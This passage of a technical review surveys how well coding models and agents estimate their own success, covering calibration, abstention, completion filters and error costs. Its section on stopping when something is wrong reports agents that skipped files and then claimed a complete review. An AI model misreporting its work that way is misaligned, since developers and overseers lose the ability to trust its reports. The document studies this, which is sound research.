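Such an experiment could build on the version benchmarks. It would test one model with a known training cutoff on the same tasks under three versions of a library, released well before the cutoff, just after it, and a year later. The researchers should write all the tasks after the cutoff, including those for the old version, so that the model can't have memorised the solutions. They should also keep tasks that the version change doesn't affect. VersionExec leaves out every task whose solution passes under both versions, so it is a good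 stress test but a poor guide to how often a tool would fail in ordinary use.

The tests need to be strong, and the prompt has to state the version and every name the tests require. If a confidence score depends on running the programs, it should use different inputs from those in the tests that grade them. Liu and colleagues compared such scores using two sets of databases. In all 16 comparisons, a score looked better when the same databases were used to form its groups and to grade the answers.

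The researchers would then set a threshold on the old version, say for a 5% selective risk, and keep it fixed. For each later version they would report the coverage and selective risk at that threshold, along with the full risk-coverage curve. Suppose the threshold accepts 60% of the programs at first, with 5% errors, and 55% after the change, with 20% errors. If the new curve reaches 5% risk at 30% coverage, only the threshold failed. If the error rate stays near 20% however few programs the tool accepts, the ranking by confidence failed. Repeating the analysis on a mixture of old and new tasks would show whether confidence scores are still comparable between the two.

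A second run with the new documentation in the prompt would help find the cause. If the old threshold works again, the model lacked information about the library, and a tool could supply it. If the threshold still misses errors, the confidence score is a poor guide to this kind of code even when the model has the documentation.

The experiment would need many more tasks than some of these benchmarks have. If a tool accepts all 30 UpdatedAPI projects and its true error rate is 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 5.5 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 10% from the promised 5%. With 400 accepted programs for each version, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

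## Coding agents and assistants in use

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the output and chooses its next step, often hundreds of times. Each step depends on earlier ones, so one early mistake can make all the later work wrong. Running the whole agent ten times to see whether the results agree takes a lot of compute, and the probability of the last few tokens is weak evidence about the whole job. The model has often never seen the repository, so some distribution shift is normal. But an agent can run the code and write its own tests, and a developer can ask how confident it is before, during or after the work.

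### Predicting success on real repositories

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested estimates made at all three moments on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the repository but not run anything. After the work, it either reviewed the patch in the ordinary way or looked for bugs before giving its estimate.

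| Model (actual success rate) | Before: predicted | AUROC | After, review: predicted | AUROC | After, bug hunt: predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

All the estimates were far too high, which a developer could correct with a few dozen checked patches. Poor ranking is harder to fix. The AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64 are well below what image classifiers achieve, and seeing the finished patch didn't help. With 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, so the differences between columns may be chance. In one task, the estimate before the work was 45%, because the fix required the exact name of a browser setting. After the review it rose to 82% because the patch looked sensible, but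 the patch failed.

Looking for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by 11 points on right patches and 12 on wrong ones, so it mostly shifted the scores without helping to separate the two groups. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews adjusted the scores more accurately, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30, probably by giving almost every patch a confidence near 35%. For Claude, looking for bugs lowered confidence by 16 points on wrong patches and 8 on right ones. This looks like a real improvement in ranking right patches above wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

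Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Combining models had worked much better in the experiments that ran sampled programs and compared their behaviour. Here the models only predicted whether they would succeed, and all three were too optimistic.

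In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, but it fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for an estimate after every command on SWE-bench Verified, and the Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different Claude models and tasks, but it probably also matters that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer. Neither kind of estimate reliably improved with more information. Only four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting than after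 the first command.

### Declining a task in advance

Barkan and colleagues also gave models a reason to decline tasks they would probably fail. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a Python function. The model earned $1 for a correct function and lost $1 for a wrong one, so it should accept a contract when its chance of success is above 50%. Every model could solve half of the tasks and none could solve the other half, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average.

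The models' decisions mostly fitted their own stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts and began to make money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve. It had in effect raised its threshold for accepting contracts without changing how it ranked them, which was enough to make money because its ranking was already better than chance. The decisions were easier than they would be in real work, because a general sense of what is hard for language models would be enough to tell the two kinds of task apart.

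Training can also teach a model to decline problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make two small Qwen3 models choose between "solve" and "delegate" before writing an answer. They trained the models on maths or science only, then tested them on 722 Python problems, a large shift. Without the training, both models tried to solve every problem. After training on maths, the 1.7-billion-parameter model attempted 83% of them. The published scores imply an error rate of roughly 33% on the problems it attempted, compared with 42% on all the problems. It would have got about six in seven of the delegated problems wrong.

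Each model's choices also matched its own abilities more closely than the abilities of an unrelated model, so the training taught more than which problems are hard in general. However, the problems were short functions, and nobody has shown that the same training works for an agent in a large repository.

### Other readers and past results

Another approach is to have a second model read the record of a finished run. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the harder tasks in SWE-benchVerified, where the agents succeeded 73% of the time. When asked directly how confident they were that a run had succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.57 and the much smaller Qwen-3.8 27B had 0.66.

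Their own method splits "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the loop covers every item", gets a confidence score for each and multiplies the scores. With Qwen, this halved the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.57. Multiplying lowers high scores more or less automatically, since ten claims at 0.97 each give 0.74, but it doesn't necessarily lower the scores of failed runs more than those of successful ones.

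King and colleagues also measured how much a user would gain by acting on the scores, averaged over many possible penalties for a mistake, with 0 for always abstaining. GPT-5.6 Sol's direct estimates scored −0.04 and the new method with Qwen scored 0.37. Giving every patch the same confidence, 73%, would do about as well. This constant scores about 0.38 if a user who accepts patches above a confidence t gains 1 from each right patch and loses t/(1 − t) from each wrong one. The method's advantage could therefore come entirely from getting the average level right, although a developer would need some checked runs to know that the level is 73%.

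Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, use checked runs more directly. They store a model's past tasks with its stated confidence and the outcome. For a new task, they look up the 50 most similar cases and calculate the share that succeeded, then average that share with a new confidence estimate the model gives after reading the record.

On SWE-bench Verified, stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 across four models, and adding the record raised this to 0.78 to 0.85. These figures are much higher than those of Kaddour and colleagues. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues had the models write each patch in a single call, which probably produces more failures that are easy to see. King and colleagues also left out the easier tasks, which make ranking look better.

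A record of past results from a different collection of coding tasks worked as well on SWE-bench as a record from SWE-bench itself, so such records seem to remain useful after a moderate change of code base. The results have to come from an independent check. When the model graded its own past work, the record was worse than one with no outcomes, because the model had marked its confident mistakes as successes.

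When confidence scores rank cases well, dropping the least confident 10% can raise the success rate considerably. On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps, it raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 80.5% to 89.2%. Almost all the dropped cases were failures, since dropping only failures would have raised the rate to 89.4%.

Users of open models can also train a probe on the network's activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small models on interactive Bash, SQL and Python tasks. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.70, and probes had 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, the setting in which probes for single programs had also scored best.

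### The models of autumn 2026

Newer agents are far more capable, but they still overrate their work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database. The agents could check their work on a set of visible cases, but other cases were hidden. Scores were on average 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, and the agents overestimated their hidden-case scores by 21 points. An agent that gave its visible-case score as its forecast would have been off by about as much, so the agents seem not to have allowed for the drop.

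The visible cases were still useful for ranking. For the seven strongest models, picking the best of eight attempts by hidden score would add 14 to 18 points, and picking by visible score gained about half as much. Image classifiers show a similar pattern, in which confidence levels become unreliable before the ranking by confidence does.

*AgentTime* (2026) reports similar errors on ProgramBench, another coding benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their estimates correlated little with the results. On one large project, two agents detected that the work had gone badly but still estimated scores of about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

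Unnoticed mistakes also become part of the code that the next task builds on. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests on the same project, without telling them whether each request had succeeded. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. That comparison exaggerates the damage, because even if failures were independent, a 5% failure rate would leave only 36% of chains without a failure. It is fairer to compare the 95% with the share of individual requests completed within the chains, which averaged 74%. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

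The agents treated a request as finished when their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. As reviewers, they were right only 53% of the time about whether an implementation worked. A single outside message that something was wrong, with one chance to fix it, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

Part of the difficulty may be that models prefer their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks drawn from Epoch's research. The models were comparing two pieces of work, so the result doesn't measure abstention. Kaddour and colleagues had found no consistent self-preference across models. GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, and some of that gap was deserved, while Gemini rated GPT's patches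 19 points above its own.

### Stopping when something is wrong

An agent may recognise a problem and carry on anyway. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, built impossible tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it formally gave up for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. The formal procedure may explain some of the gap, since an agent that explained the problem in the wrong place got no credit.

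Changing the agent's instructions and control software raised the share of correct responses from 45% to 94% on the tasks used to choose the changes. In a separate test with customer-service tasks, a version chosen only for giving up correctly did no better on new impossible tasks, and its success rate on new possible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. Tests of whether an agent abstains correctly therefore need to include both possible and impossible tasks.

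A developer can't rely on the agent's final report to reveal the problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents to review every file in a set. The agents skipped files in 68% of runs, and 80% of those runs ended with a report that claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read them all.

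### Suggestions that a tool doesn't show

Completion tools suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types, but for years they have sometimes shown no suggestion. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar examined the code of GitHub Copilot's editor extension and found a small filter, a logistic regression whose 11 inputs included the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the filter's score was below 15%, the extension showed nothing.

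Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested a more elaborate filter offline, on records from 535 Copilot users. The filter predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion, and it could have hidden a significant fraction of the suggestions that programmers rejected. Because the test was offline, it can't show how programmers would have behaved if they had seen fewer suggestions.

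The company behind the Cursor editor has published a live result. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it describes training the suggestion model itself on programmers' responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

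so the model should make a suggestion when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of opportunities programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to read. The model's suggestions also changed, so withholding may not explain all of the improvement.

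A programmer's acceptance of a suggestion doesn't show that the code is correct. Programmers accept code with bugs, accept rough drafts they plan to rewrite, and reject correct code because they wanted something else. Mozannar and colleagues found that choosing suggestions by how likely programmers are to accept them can lower the suggestions' quality. After a library changes, a call to the old method may look right to a programmer who remembers the old version, so a filter trained on acceptance could still give such calls high confidence scores.

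### The cost of an error

Whether any of these confidence scores is good enough depends on what happens to a wrong answer. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody detects, and R the cost of having a person review the output. A tool should answer without review when

e × L < R, or e < R / L.

This is Chow's rule, with the cost of abstaining expressed as a share of the cost of an error.

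If an agent commits code overnight with nobody watching, a review takes 20 minutes, and an undetected bug causes ten hours of extra work, the agent should commit only when e is below 20/600, or 3.3%. If later work builds on the commit, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, L is higher and the limit on e is lower.

For a completion, the programmer is already there, so R is the time lost by doing without the suggestion. Suppose typing the line takes three seconds and reading a wrong suggestion takes one. A wrong suggestion takes up four seconds, because the programmer still has to type the line. The tool should therefore show any suggestion with e below 3/4, meaning a better than 25% chance of being right, which is the same threshold as in Cursor's example.

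That calculation assumes that the programmer catches every error. If one in 1,000 wrong suggestions goes unnoticed and wastes an hour, the average time lost per wrong suggestion rises by 3.6 seconds and the limit drops to 39%. If one in 100 goes unnoticed, the limit is 7.5%. A lenient threshold therefore makes sense for a completion tool only if people read what it suggests.

The agents tested on SWE-bench Pro were far from meeting the limit for unattended commits. GPT-5.2-Codex was wrong 65% of the time, and its reviews had an AUROC of 0.58. If the confidence scores of right and wrong patches followed two bell curves of equal width, about 53% of the patches in its most confident tenth would still be wrong. A developer using such an agent would need to review every patch.

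A shift does more harm where the limit on errors is strict. Suppose that on familiar code, 3% of the unattended commits that pass the threshold are wrong, and the expected time lost to errors is 18 minutes per commit, slightly less than a review takes. If a library update raises the error rate to 12% and the confidence scores don't change, the expected loss is 72 minutes per commit, more than three times as long as a review. A completion tool whose suggestions go from 30% wrong to 50% wrong is still worth using if the programmer catches every error, but not if the programmer misses one in 1,000.
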